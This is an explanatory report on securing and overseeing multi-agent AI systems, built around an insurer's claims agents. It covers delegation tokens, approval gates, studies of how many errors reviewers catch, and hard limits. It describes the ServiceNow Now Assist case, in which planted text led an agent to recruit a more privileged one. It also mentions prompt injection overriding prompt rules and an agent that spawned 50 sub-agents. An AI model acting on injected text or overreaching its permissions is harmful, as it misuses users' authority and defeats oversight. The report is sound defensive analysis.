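Hardy's compiler received a file name, which a careful programmer could have checked, whereas an agent has to decide whether a request in ordinary language, often with a plausible reason attached, makes sense. An attacker who controls the coordinator can write both the request and the reason.

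In November 2025, the security company AppOmni demonstrated this weakness in Now Assist, a set of agents from the business-software company ServiceNow. Under the default settings, agents could discover and recruit one another. Text planted in a record led a low-privilege agent to recruit a more powerful one, which could then read or change records that whoever planted the text could not reach. The agents worked with the permissions of the employee who started the task. ServiceNow responded that the system was working as intended and clarified its documentation. The demonstration establishes that the weakness exists in a commercial product, but not how often anyone exploits it.

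The usual remedy is for the deputy to act with the requester's authority, and only for that task. The file agent's requests to the database then need to identify that requester.

### Credentials that record who acts for whom

Many online services use the OAuth 2.0 standard to let one program act for a user in another. South and colleagues give the example of a calendar service that reads a user's travel plans from an airline. The user approves once, without sharing their airline password with the calendar service, and an authorisation server issues a token, a digital pass that specifies what the calendar may do.

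*AI Identity* (2026) argues that agents break two of OAuth's assumptions: that a person is present to consent, and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. South and colleagues explain, however, that OAuth's designers did intend access to continue while the user is offline. The problem is that the user consents at the start, before anyone knows which sub-agents the task will involve. *AI Identity* finds that developers often respond by letting the agent reuse the user's own token or by giving it a broad, permanent key. In both cases the organisation can no longer tell who did what.

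An extension to OAuth handles longer chains. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another. They distinguish impersonation, where the service sees only the user, from delegation, where the token names both the user and the program acting for them. If a handler named Maria starts a claim, an exchange with delegation could work like this:

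1. The coordinator calls the payment agent and presents a token showing that it acts for Maria.
2. The payment agent sends that token to the authorisation server, along with proof of its own identity, and asks for one that the payment system will accept.
3. The server checks both and issues a new token. It names Maria as the person represented, the payment agent as the current actor and the coordinator as the previous actor. It allows one kind of action and might expire after a minute.
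4. The payment system checks the new token before it accepts the request.

The token records earlier actors in nested layers, with the oldest in the innermost layer, so an investigator can later read the whole chain to help explain a confused deputy. But under the standard, the payment system must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information. It therefore cannot refuse a payment just because the request came through an agent that reads strangers' letters. The insurer has to prevent a confused deputy earlier, when the authorisation server decides what the new token allows.

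The standard also does not require each new token to be narrower than the last. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal for extending a related login standard, would prohibit agents from passing on more permissions than they hold. It would also require every service to validate the whole delegation chain and let an organisation cap the chain's length. An agent could still pass on all its permissions, so the insurer would have to decide how many to remove at each step.

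South and colleagues propose a more detailed record with three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and may list its known limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states the purpose, limits and expiry date of the delegation. This would help when agents from different organisations interact. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. Without proof of identity on both sides, an impostor could submit false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject genuine ones because it could not verify the sender.

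### The standards drafts of 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which published the RFC 8693 standard, has several newer drafts on the subject, but none has become a standard.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) mostly combines existing standards. Every agent would have its own identity, and its token would name both the agent and any user it acts for. A tool would have to exchange the token it receives instead of forwarding it, because forwarding creates more places where the token could be stolen. The language model must never see a credential, so that a prompt injection cannot make it reveal one. The draft has advanced further than a typical individual proposal, as an IETF working group had adopted its text by September and replaced it with the group's own draft.

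Two other drafts address gaps in the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking the list of actors through several exchanges. It proposes six options, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to describe actors across different types of token.

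For now, an insurer that controls all its own agents and its authorisation server can enforce these rules itself. It should not rely on the record of actors staying intact once a request passes to another company's agent, because the software there may drop or misread that record.

### What a shared account hides

OpenAI advises against having all the agents share one account, although this is simpler. If $900 goes to the wrong repair firm, for example, the insurer will want to know how it happened.

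| How the agent logs in | What the payment log shows | What the insurer can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | "Claims service" | Every agent in the group |
| Impersonation | Maria | Maria's access, or the tokens issued in her name |
| Delegation | Maria, through the payment agent, called by the coordinator | The payment agent |

If the agents share an account, the insurer cannot tell from the payment log whether the payment agent misread an invoice or the mail agent made a payment it should not have been able to make. Impersonation is worse for Maria, because she appears to have sent the money herself. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents already often impersonate users, for example by working through a browser where the user is logged in, and that outside services may have no way to detect this.

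A shared account also undoes the narrowing of each agent's permissions. The account needs every permission that any agent in the group needs, so the file agent can make payments and the mail agent can search every file. An attacker who controls any one agent can then use all of these permissions directly, without tricking another agent into misusing its own (a confused deputy attack).

Temporary sub-agents make separate identities harder to maintain. If the coordinator creates 30 of them in a morning, somebody has to issue and retire 30 identities. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create other agents. For now, it advises issuing every identity from one central system, tying each to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and making permissions non-transferable by default.

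### How one failure spreads

Tiers describe what a group of agents could do, but an organisation also needs to know which agents to stop when one goes wrong. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a model for financial firms that represents agents as a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. If an agent fails a behavioural test, the failure spreads along the arrows to every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

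Each agent has a risk score of its own, and failures upstream add to it:

Composite score = own score + 15 × failed agents upstream + 5 × blocked agents upstream

The agent's own score is 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × a score for its tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the penalties of 15 and 5 rather than measuring them, so they do not use the composite score to decide which agents to stop. Under their simpler rule, an agent that passes its own test is still blocked if any agent upstream has failed. The composite score only indicates how badly the upstream failure affects the agent.

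The model was tested in a simulation of 17 invented agents with 15 connections, not on real systems. When the agent that executed trades was made to fail its test, the rule blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running. One of the six was an agent that raised alerts when trades broke the firm's limits. Its score rose from 16.4 to 36.4 because it had one failed and one blocked agent upstream.

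The simulation used synthetic data and no language model. Narayanan and Nagaraj also prove that their rule always blocks exactly the agents downstream of a failure, so the simulation was almost certain to produce this result. It checks that the software follows the rule. It is still unknown whether errors in real agents spread along the same connections, and how often.

The model also fits the insurer's group less well than the example, because the coordinator uses the file agent's results and the file agent works from the coordinator's requests, so the arrows form a loop. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by treating each round of work as a separate copy of the agents, up to a fixed number of rounds. In the insurer's group, a failed file agent would then block the coordinator, which would block the mail and payment agents in the next round. Stopping the whole group may be right after an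 attack, but it would disrupt a lot of work if the file agent had only formatted dates badly.

The model does not replace a combined list of powers, because it tracks failures, not abilities. The file agent and mail agent that could leak settlement limits might both pass every test and receive no penalty. The scoring can even put one agent of such a pair in the lowest tier (Tier 3 in this scheme). One simulated agent lands there with a score of 9.2, although it can search the company's logs and documents through 60 read-only tools. The formula caps the effect of tools so that a long list of harmless ones cannot raise an agent's tier, but those 60 tools could do much more harm if the agent were connected to a mail agent.

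### Errors along a chain and runaway spawning

Long chains also fail without an attacker. If each step in a 20-step task succeeds 99% of the time and one failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

| Steps | Each step succeeds 99% of the time | Same, with a check that catches and fixes 80% of errors at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
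| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that the steps fail independently. Real chains can do better, because a later agent may notice that an amount looks wrong, or worse, if one wrong figure leads to several wrong actions. IMDA gives the example of an invented stock figure that causes later agents to order far too much or too little, but does not measure how often this happens. A check by an agent on the same model also helps less than the table suggests, because it may repeat the mistake.

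Agents that work well individually can still fail as a group. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The first agent could promise a customer a refund that the second then refuses, and testing each agent separately would not reveal the problem.

Agents that can create sub-agents may create too many. Anthropic reported in 2025 that early versions of its research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Anthropic reduced the problem by telling the lead agent how many sub-agents different kinds of question need. In a research tool, this mistake mainly increases the computing bill, but at the insurer, 50 sub-agents might each write to the same claimant.

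The number of sub-agents grows quickly if they can create their own. If every agent may create three others, two levels of delegation can produce 12 sub-agents, and five levels can produce 363. An instruction to the lead agent does not guarantee that delegation stays within a limit, so the harness should enforce a maximum depth, a maximum number of agents running at once and a shared budget for the whole task. OpenAI advises companies to test for runaway execution and to confirm that the limits on delegation hold.

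### When approval of the plan does not cover the action

A company might have a person approve the coordinator's plan and then let the sub-agents carry it out. This takes much less time than approving every action, but the plan only describes intentions, and the sub-agents fill in the details later. For example, Maria might approve a plan to get two repair quotes and pay the cheaper firm up to $3,000 without knowing which firm that will be.

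| What Maria approved | What a sub-agent did | Why her approval did not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask two firms for quotes | Sent both firms the whole claim file, including an injury report | The plan did not say what to attach |
| Pay the cheaper firm up to $3,000 | Paid a criminal's account named in a forged quote | The account number arrived after she approved the plan |
| Arrange the repair | Created another agent, which signed a contract with a cancellation fee | Neither the agent nor the contract existed when she approved the plan |

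The coordinator followed the plan in all three cases. Maria could have read it with great care and still not prevented any of them.

Kasselman and colleagues address part of this problem. In their draft, a click on "approve" in the agent's own window authorises nothing until the authorisation server turns it into a grant that other systems can verify. The draft also uses transaction tokens to tie a request to details such as the amount, and a token becomes invalid if someone changes those details. If the insurer included the account number in the token, the payment system could reject the payment to the criminal's account. For approvals partway through a task, they suggest an existing protocol that sends a request to the user's phone, but they concede that it does not fit this use well and may need more design work.

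The insurer can let Maria's approval of the plan cover steps that do little harm, such as looking up repair firms. But a person needs to separately approve sending the injury report, paying a new account and signing a contract, each just before the sub-agent's action takes effect. Each approval request should show the actual attachment, account or contract.

The coordinator's approval is not enough, because the coordinator and the payment agent have both read the same forged quote. The insurer should therefore not count one agent's approval of another as an independent decision when working out the group's maximum completed effect.

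## What human approval catches and what it misses

Suppose the insurer keeps the claims agent in a lower tier by having a handler approve each payment, letter and record change before it takes effect. This justifies the lower tier only if the handler notices when an action is wrong. In experiments published in 2026, people who reviewed agents' work caught roughly 40% to 65% of the mistakes, and they were often confident about the ones they missed. Approval that catches half the errors is still useful, but the insurer would be wrong to assume that every approved action is safe.

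### Forms of approval

Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts an agent's actions into three classes. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so they run without human involvement. Notify actions are medium-risk and also run without approval, but the system notifies an operator. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit consent before they run. A company can also require approval above a set threshold, such as a payment size, and audit any class of action later.

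| Form | When a person looks | Example for the claims agent | What happens to a wrong $900 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before every action | A handler checks all 400 actions | It waits, and the handler may stop it |
| Approve above a threshold | Before the larger actions | A handler checks payments above $1,000 | It goes out unchecked |
| Notify | As the action happens | A handler gets a message about each payment | It goes out, and the handler can ask for it back |
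| Audit later | Days or weeks afterwards | A reviewer checks a sample of last month's payments | The money has probably gone, but the reviewer may find the cause |

A notice is most useful if someone can still undo the action after reading it, as with a wrong note in a claim file. After a wrong instant payment, the notice may only help someone stop the next one.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "over the loop" for a person who sets goals and reviews overall results. It recommends combining several forms of oversight, depending on the stakes. Reviewing many results together can reveal a pattern that no single approval would, as it did at the drug company whose quality team had approved all of the AI tool's risk ratings.

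Approval can also involve more than a yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how a person using Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either confirm an action or take back control to change its details or add context. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan and requiring them to write a reason before they approve or reject a high-risk action. Editing lets a handler correct a wrong account number without making the agent try again, and requiring a reason prevents the handler from approving with a single click.

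Some approvals also cover later actions. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. The software asks for approval again if a later command fits the approved pattern but looks riskier. If a claims handler could tick "always allow payments to this firm", every later invoice in that firm's name, including a forged one, could be paid without human approval.

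### What the reviewer needs to see

A handler cannot judge a request that reads "run payment tool, vendor 8812, claim 4417". The handler needs to know what the action will do, which resource it will affect and where any money or data will go. Knowing what the agent assumed also helps.

| | Request that names only the tool | Request that a handler can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Run payment tool | Send $900 today; the bank may be unable to recall it |
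| Resource | Claim 4417 | The claims account; the payment also closes claim 4417 |
| Destination | Vendor 8812 | Harbour Roofing, at an account first seen in yesterday's email |
| Assumption | Not shown | The agent found no inspection report and assumed storm damage |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. People rarely post about an approval that worked, so these counts do not measure how often review fails.

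Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen the result and accepted it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. The insurer could likewise hold batch payments until a handler has accepted the day's list of recipients and amounts, before the bank's deadline. This method does not work for reading data, because nobody can undo a read.

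It is less clear whether to show the agent's reasoning. AWS recommends including it, along with an impact assessment and a history of the agent's actions. But Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not accurately describe why it acted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that never sees the agent's explanations, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

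People also tend to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). This is a reason to show payment approvers the evidence before the agent's decision, as with refused claims.

### The reviewer's load

Checking the claims agent's 400 daily actions at two minutes each, instead of the three assumed so far, would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, so the insurer would need two full-time handlers. Since 199 of every 200 actions are correct, each handler would check 200 actions a day to find one error. A handler who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time and would finish much earlier.

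*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails. At the insurer, two missed errors a day at $200 each would hardly stand out in the accounts, so nobody would have an obvious reason to ask whether the handlers were still reading what they approved.

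Handlers have less work if they check only the actions that most need it. Of the agent's daily actions, 50 are free-text letters, 40 are payments and 30 are changes to sensitive fields such as fault or bank details. Checking those 120 would take four hours, plus the time for longer reviews of refused claims. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for a similar approach in a US government consultation, saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. But most of the 120 actions would be correct, so the handler would still see long runs of requests with nothing wrong.

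### Complacency and over-correction

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did not have this difficulty when monitoring was their only task. A handler who approves payments between phone calls may therefore miss more than one who spends an hour only on approvals.

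Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while people without it noticed 97% of the same events. People with the aid also followed wrong advice that reliable instruments contradicted.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence, the kind of case a company would most want to send to a person. Participants who saw the model's suggestions adopted them 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Sending uncertain cases to a person may therefore achieve little if that person also sees the agent's answer.

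People can also make a good system worse by overruling it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants used a model that was 90% accurate to help them judge whether statements were lies. Their accuracy was 76%, because they overruled many of the model's correct judgements. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so the result may not apply to checking an invoice. It is more relevant to a claims handler deciding whether a claimant is honest.

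### Experiments on reviewing agents' work

Three studies from 2026 measured how many of an agent's mistakes people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave people code from an agent that sometimes contained a hidden defect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people the finished work of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan had people supervise a simulated personal assistant that did some things nobody had asked for.

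| Experiment | Reviewers | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew at least basic Python | 39% of hidden defects |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees of a technology company | 39%, 52% or 65% of wrong answers, depending on the display |
| Yan, approving every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 60% of unrequested actions |
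| Yan, deciding what a model passed on | 44 people from the same pool | 54% of unrequested actions |
| Yan, setting rules in advance | 35 people from the same pool | 40% of unrequested actions |

In Dissanayake's study, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the hidden defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix it. They went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 tasks, but in 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as rerunning an example, and in five they produced evidence of the defect without recognising it.

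One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, so a test with ordinary charges could not reveal it. Similarly, a handler who confirms that a payment matches the invoice will not discover that the policy excludes the damage. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for beginners.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people, but the claims agent would typically perform about 199 correct actions between errors.

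In Grunde-McLaughlin's comparison, the display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, and a flowchart of the agent's steps did worst. The tasks differed between displays, so the display may not account for the whole gap. In a further study, the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. An insurer that buys a better approval screen should measure how many errors reviewers catch as well as how quickly they find them.

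Yan's results are the most encouraging for approval gates. The people who reviewed every action had no rulebook, yet they blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Most of them allowed one unrequested action that many users would welcome, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

Asking people less often did not make them more careful. In one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to people, including all seven unrequested ones. People in this group blocked slightly fewer of those seven than people who were asked about every action. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The task took about ten minutes,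 so it did not test how a full day of requests affects attention.

The people who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision. At that pace, one handler could clear the insurer's queue of 400 in under an hour. But the approvers blocked about 6% of the necessary actions. A handler with the same record would stop about one of the day's two wrong actions and some 23 correct ones, and each correct action stopped might delay a genuine claim.

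None of these percentages applies directly to the insurer. Between a third and two thirds of the items in these experiments contained a mistake, compared with one in 200 for the claims agent. Rare errors are probably harder to catch. But claims handlers know their subject and have more at stake than volunteers in a simulation. If they caught 39% of errors instead of the 80% assumed earlier, checking everything would save $156 a day, or less than $12 per hour of review.

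### How people use approval in practice

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's article on auto mode. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully.

A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer of the claims agent would accept 99.5% of its actions.

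Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share is over 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar progression, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable for code in a test environment, where a programmer can undo a bad edit, but interrupting an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has already sent.

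Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

Human involvement was less common in complex work, appearing in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude made these classifications from limited context, so some agents may have had reviewers it could not see, and some actions may have been simulations.

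An insurer's agent could need approval much more often than Anthropic's sample suggests. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample were irreversible, and at that rate, requiring approval for all of them would interrupt an agent about once in 125 actions. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering. The claims agent sends 200 messages and makes 40 payments a day, so about 60% of its actions would be hard or impossible to take back.

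### When a gate may be worse than none

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that an agent with an unreliable human fallback can be riskier than a well-bounded agent with none. Hsu is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. The paper, a working draft, uses an autonomy scale from T0 to T4, which is separate from the three risk tiers used here. The argument runs as follows:

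1. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and calls on a person when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. At T4, nobody approves actions at the time, but software blocks anything outside set limits.
2. People who supervise a competent system tend to become slow, disengaged and quick to approve by reflex.
3. An agent whose reviewers approve by reflex therefore really operates at T3, even if its settings require approval for everything.
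4. A T3 agent depends on a person who may fail when needed. A T4 agent depends on limits and a safe stopping state that the company can test in advance.
5. A well-designed T4 agent may therefore be safer than a T3 agent with an unreliable person behind it.

Suppose the handlers who review the claims agent's payments approve almost by reflex and stop only 20% of wrong payments, whether honest mistakes or fraud. In the first version, the handlers are the main safeguard, and the only other limit is $5,000 per payment. The second version has no handlers, but it keeps the $5,000 limit and adds a limit of $50,000 a day.

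| | Reflexive approval, no daily limit | No approval, $50,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payment errors on an ordinary day, at $300 before review | $240 | $300 |
| One day under an attacker's control | Up to $1.6 million | Up to $50,000 |

The version without handlers costs $60 more on an ordinary day but could lose about $1.55 million less on a very bad one. That smaller loss comes from the daily limit, not from the absence of handlers. The insurer could keep the handlers and also set a daily limit, which would give it the lower figure in each row. The argument is therefore good evidence against relying on a gate instead of limits, but not against having a gate.

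An approval gate could still do harm if it makes a company careless about other safeguards. Managers who believe that a person checks every payment may see less need for a daily limit, or may give the agent broader access. Hsu and colleagues do not measure how often this happens. They support the second step with earlier research on automation and driving, and offer no data comparing actual T3 and T4 agents.

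Their third step implies that the insurer's claims agent belongs in Tier 3 if the handlers approve by reflex, even though a person clicks "approve" every time.

### What a person can add

Software limits stop only what someone thought to forbid. In Anthropic's shop experiment, two agents were ready to agree to an illegal onion contract until a person pointed out the law. Probably no one would have written a rule against this beforehand. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that people often worked out what they wanted only after seeing what the agent had done. When an agent compared the cost of aquarium passes and day tickets, some participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day, and they wanted to handle this in different ways. Because of this, the researchers expect human review to remain important even as models improve.

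A person may also make different mistakes from the agent. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person caught someone else's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, and the lead agent did so in 18%, 25% and 22%. The agents also corrected the person, for example when the person said that no data existed yet but the files showed otherwise. These figures count only errors that somebody caught, so they don't measure how many went unnoticed.

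How independent the human check is depends on what the person looks at. A handler who reads the same forged invoice as the agent may well believe it too, but one who phones the repair firm gets new evidence.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. Some rules require it. The FDA, for example, told a drug maker that an authorised person must clear its agents' documents. A named handler can also explain a decision to a policyholder and reverse it. But Dissanayake and colleagues warn that giving someone final approval does not make them meaningfully responsible if they never understood the work. An insurer that gives a handler 200 approvals a day, then blames the handler for the one that was wrong, has not given them a fair chance to exercise that responsibility.

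### Testing whether oversight works

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or modify actions, how long they take, and which reviewers differ sharply from their colleagues. Hsu and colleagues also suggest occasionally inserting harmless but clearly wrong actions, intercepting them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

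| Test | Warning sign at the insurer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | No rejections or edits for several weeks | A low rate is normal if the agent is usually right |
| Response time | Many approvals within a few seconds | A slow approval may mean that the handler was away |
| Outlier reviewers | One handler rejects far fewer actions than the others | Nobody stands out if everyone is careless |
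| Planted errors | Handlers approve most of them | Real errors may be harder to spot |

The override rate is particularly hard to interpret when errors are rare. Over 20 working days, the claims agent takes 8,000 actions, of which about 40 are wrong. A handler who catches half the errors and rejects no correct actions has an override rate of 0.25%, the same as a handler who rejects 20 correct actions at random and catches no errors.

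Planted errors avoid this problem because the insurer knows which actions are wrong. If it plants four a day for 20 working days and the handlers catch 40 of the 80, their true catch rate is probably between 39% and 61%. The insurer should tell the handlers their results. Dissanayake's participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done, though some of that gain may have come from practice.

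The insurer should plant errors separately in payments, letters and record changes, because handlers may be good at checking one and poor at another. Suppose they catch 80% of the wrong payments but only 20% of the false "at fault" entries. The insurer could then count human approval of payments as a safeguard when it sets the agent's tier. It would have to treat the record changes as if nobody had approved them, which would put the agent in Tier 3.

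## Limits on agents that act without approval

If the claims agent is classified as Tier 3, the insurer must decide for each risky action whether to forbid it, have a person approve it first, or let the agent act alone within limits on the damage it can do. Most organisations will need a mixture, because an agent that can safely request a document should not necessarily be able to delete one.

### Forbid, approve or bound

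Dayos, which sorted its IT tickets into tiers, has an agent that handles about 60% of them alone, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and is not used for the other 10%. According to IMDA, Dayos currently considers production deployments and security changes too risky for agents. Dayos will reconsider some of them once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have worked in real environments.

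For the 60%, Dayos relies on being able to reverse mistakes, but reversing an action does not always undo the harm. If the agent resets a password for someone impersonating an employee, a second reset locks the impostor out but does not recover any files they copied. The boundary between tiers is also hard to draw. The agent handles access requests alone but may not modify permissions, although granting someone access usually means changing their permissions.

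*Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, by Subbarayalu, a consultant at the accounting firm PwC, recommends setting authority for each action instead of each agent. It uses five levels. At Level 1 the agent only advises, and at Level 2 it can act within approved limits. Human control increases with each level after that.

| Level | What happens | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend | A person decides what to do next | Read, summarise, recommend |
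| 2. Execute within bounds | The agent acts within approved limits | Update |
| 3. Execute with review | A person reviews the action straight afterwards and can reverse it | Delegate |
| 4. Propose | A named person approves the action first | Send externally, approve |
| 5. Human-reserved | A person takes the action | Delete |

In one of Subbarayalu's examples, an AI insurance agent wrongly confirmed in writing that a customer's annuity included a 5% downside rider. The company noticed the error three weeks later. Reading the product information was a Level 1 action, but confirming what a particular customer was entitled to should have been Level 4.

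The table is only a starting point, because one verb can cover very different actions. Changing a phone note and changing the fault field are both updates, but a false "at fault" entry can raise a premium. Subbarayalu also assesses each action on six variables, including whether it can be reversed and whether it commits the organisation. The insurer should give these variables more weight than the verb.

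### Six limits and what they miss

If the insurer lets the agent take an action alone, it can choose from six kinds of limit.

| Limit | What it checks | What enforces it | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential for one task | Whether the agent may use this system for this task | The authorisation server and the system the agent wants to use | A wrong action within the task |
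| Recipient allowlist | Whether the recipient is on an approved list | The mail or payment system | A false statement to an approved recipient |
| Cap on amount and rate | How much the agent does, and how fast | The payment system or bank | Errors and thefts below the cap |
| Hold before release | Whether anyone objects before a deadline | The outgoing queue | An error that nobody looks for in time |
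| Staged write with rollback | Whether a change passes tests before others can use it | The database | Decisions that people make after its release |
| Sample review | Whether a random selection of actions was right | A reviewer, afterwards | Anything that has already happened |

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that each cover one resource and one action. An insurer handling a roof claim, for example, could give the agent a credential that opens only that claim's file and expires after ten minutes. The agent could then not use it to open anyone else's file, even if the claimant's letter contained a hidden instruction to do so, but it could still misread the claimant's own file.

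**Allowlists.** Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* advises limiting agents' outside communications to explicitly approved entities. For payments, the allowlist should contain account numbers as well as company names. Otherwise, a forged invoice with a real repair firm's name and a criminal's account number could pass the check. The agent must not be able to edit the list.

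**Caps** limit the loss from an attack on the payment system, and they are useful for other actions too. If the agent normally sends 200 letters a day, a limit of 250 would stop it from writing to all 50,000 policyholders after one bad instruction.

A **hold** delays an action and then lets it go ahead unless someone objects, whereas a human gate blocks it until someone approves. The insurer could hold each payment for four hours and text the policyholder the amount and the name of the repair firm. A policyholder who never hired that firm would probably object. The four hours should fall in the daytime, or an attacker could get a payment released overnight while the policyholder is asleep.

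In a **staged write**, the agent writes its change to a separate area, where ordinary software tests it before releasing it to the main database. For example, the software could reject an "at fault" entry if the driver number doesn't match the one in the police report. The database keeps the old value so that a handler can restore it. For this rollback to be much use, the billing system should not read the new value until the deadline for reversing it has passed.

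**Sample review.** Over ten working days, the claims agent takes 4,000 actions, of which about 20 are wrong. If a reviewer checks 100 at random, the sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one error and a 2.5% chance of including one particular theft. Sampling is therefore reasonable for estimating how often an agent makes common mistakes, but poor for finding a single expensive one.

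### Enforcing a limit outside the model

Suppose the insurer wants to block payments above $5,000. It could put the rule in three places.

| Place | How the rule works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model reads the rule and decides whether to follow it | The model misreads it, or hidden text overrides it |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Ordinary software checks each request | The agent reaches the bank another way, such as through a browser |
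| The payment system or bank | The system refuses the payment | Someone raises the limit, or the payment is wrong but under $5,000 |

The bank's limit is the strongest because the agent can't move money without going through the bank. It works whether the agent made a mistake, followed an attacker's instructions or found a new way to use its tools. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

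A gateway is still a far better way to limit an agent than a prompt. IMDA prefers access controls that block an agent from calling a tool over instructions not to use it. The drug maker MSD is building a gateway layer to enforce its policies and will not enable its most autonomous agents until that layer is ready.

However, the bank knows less than the insurer. It can see that $900 is going to a roofing firm, but not whether a storm damaged the roof. So the insurer needs to check the claim in its own payment system, and only that system should hold credentials the bank accepts. If the agent also has a banking login, it can bypass the check.

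A company may also use a second AI model to look for suspicious payments. OpenAI calls this an advisory check and warns against relying on it alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically. The second model might flag an odd invoice that a fixed rule would accept, but the same forged evidence could lead both models to the wrong result.

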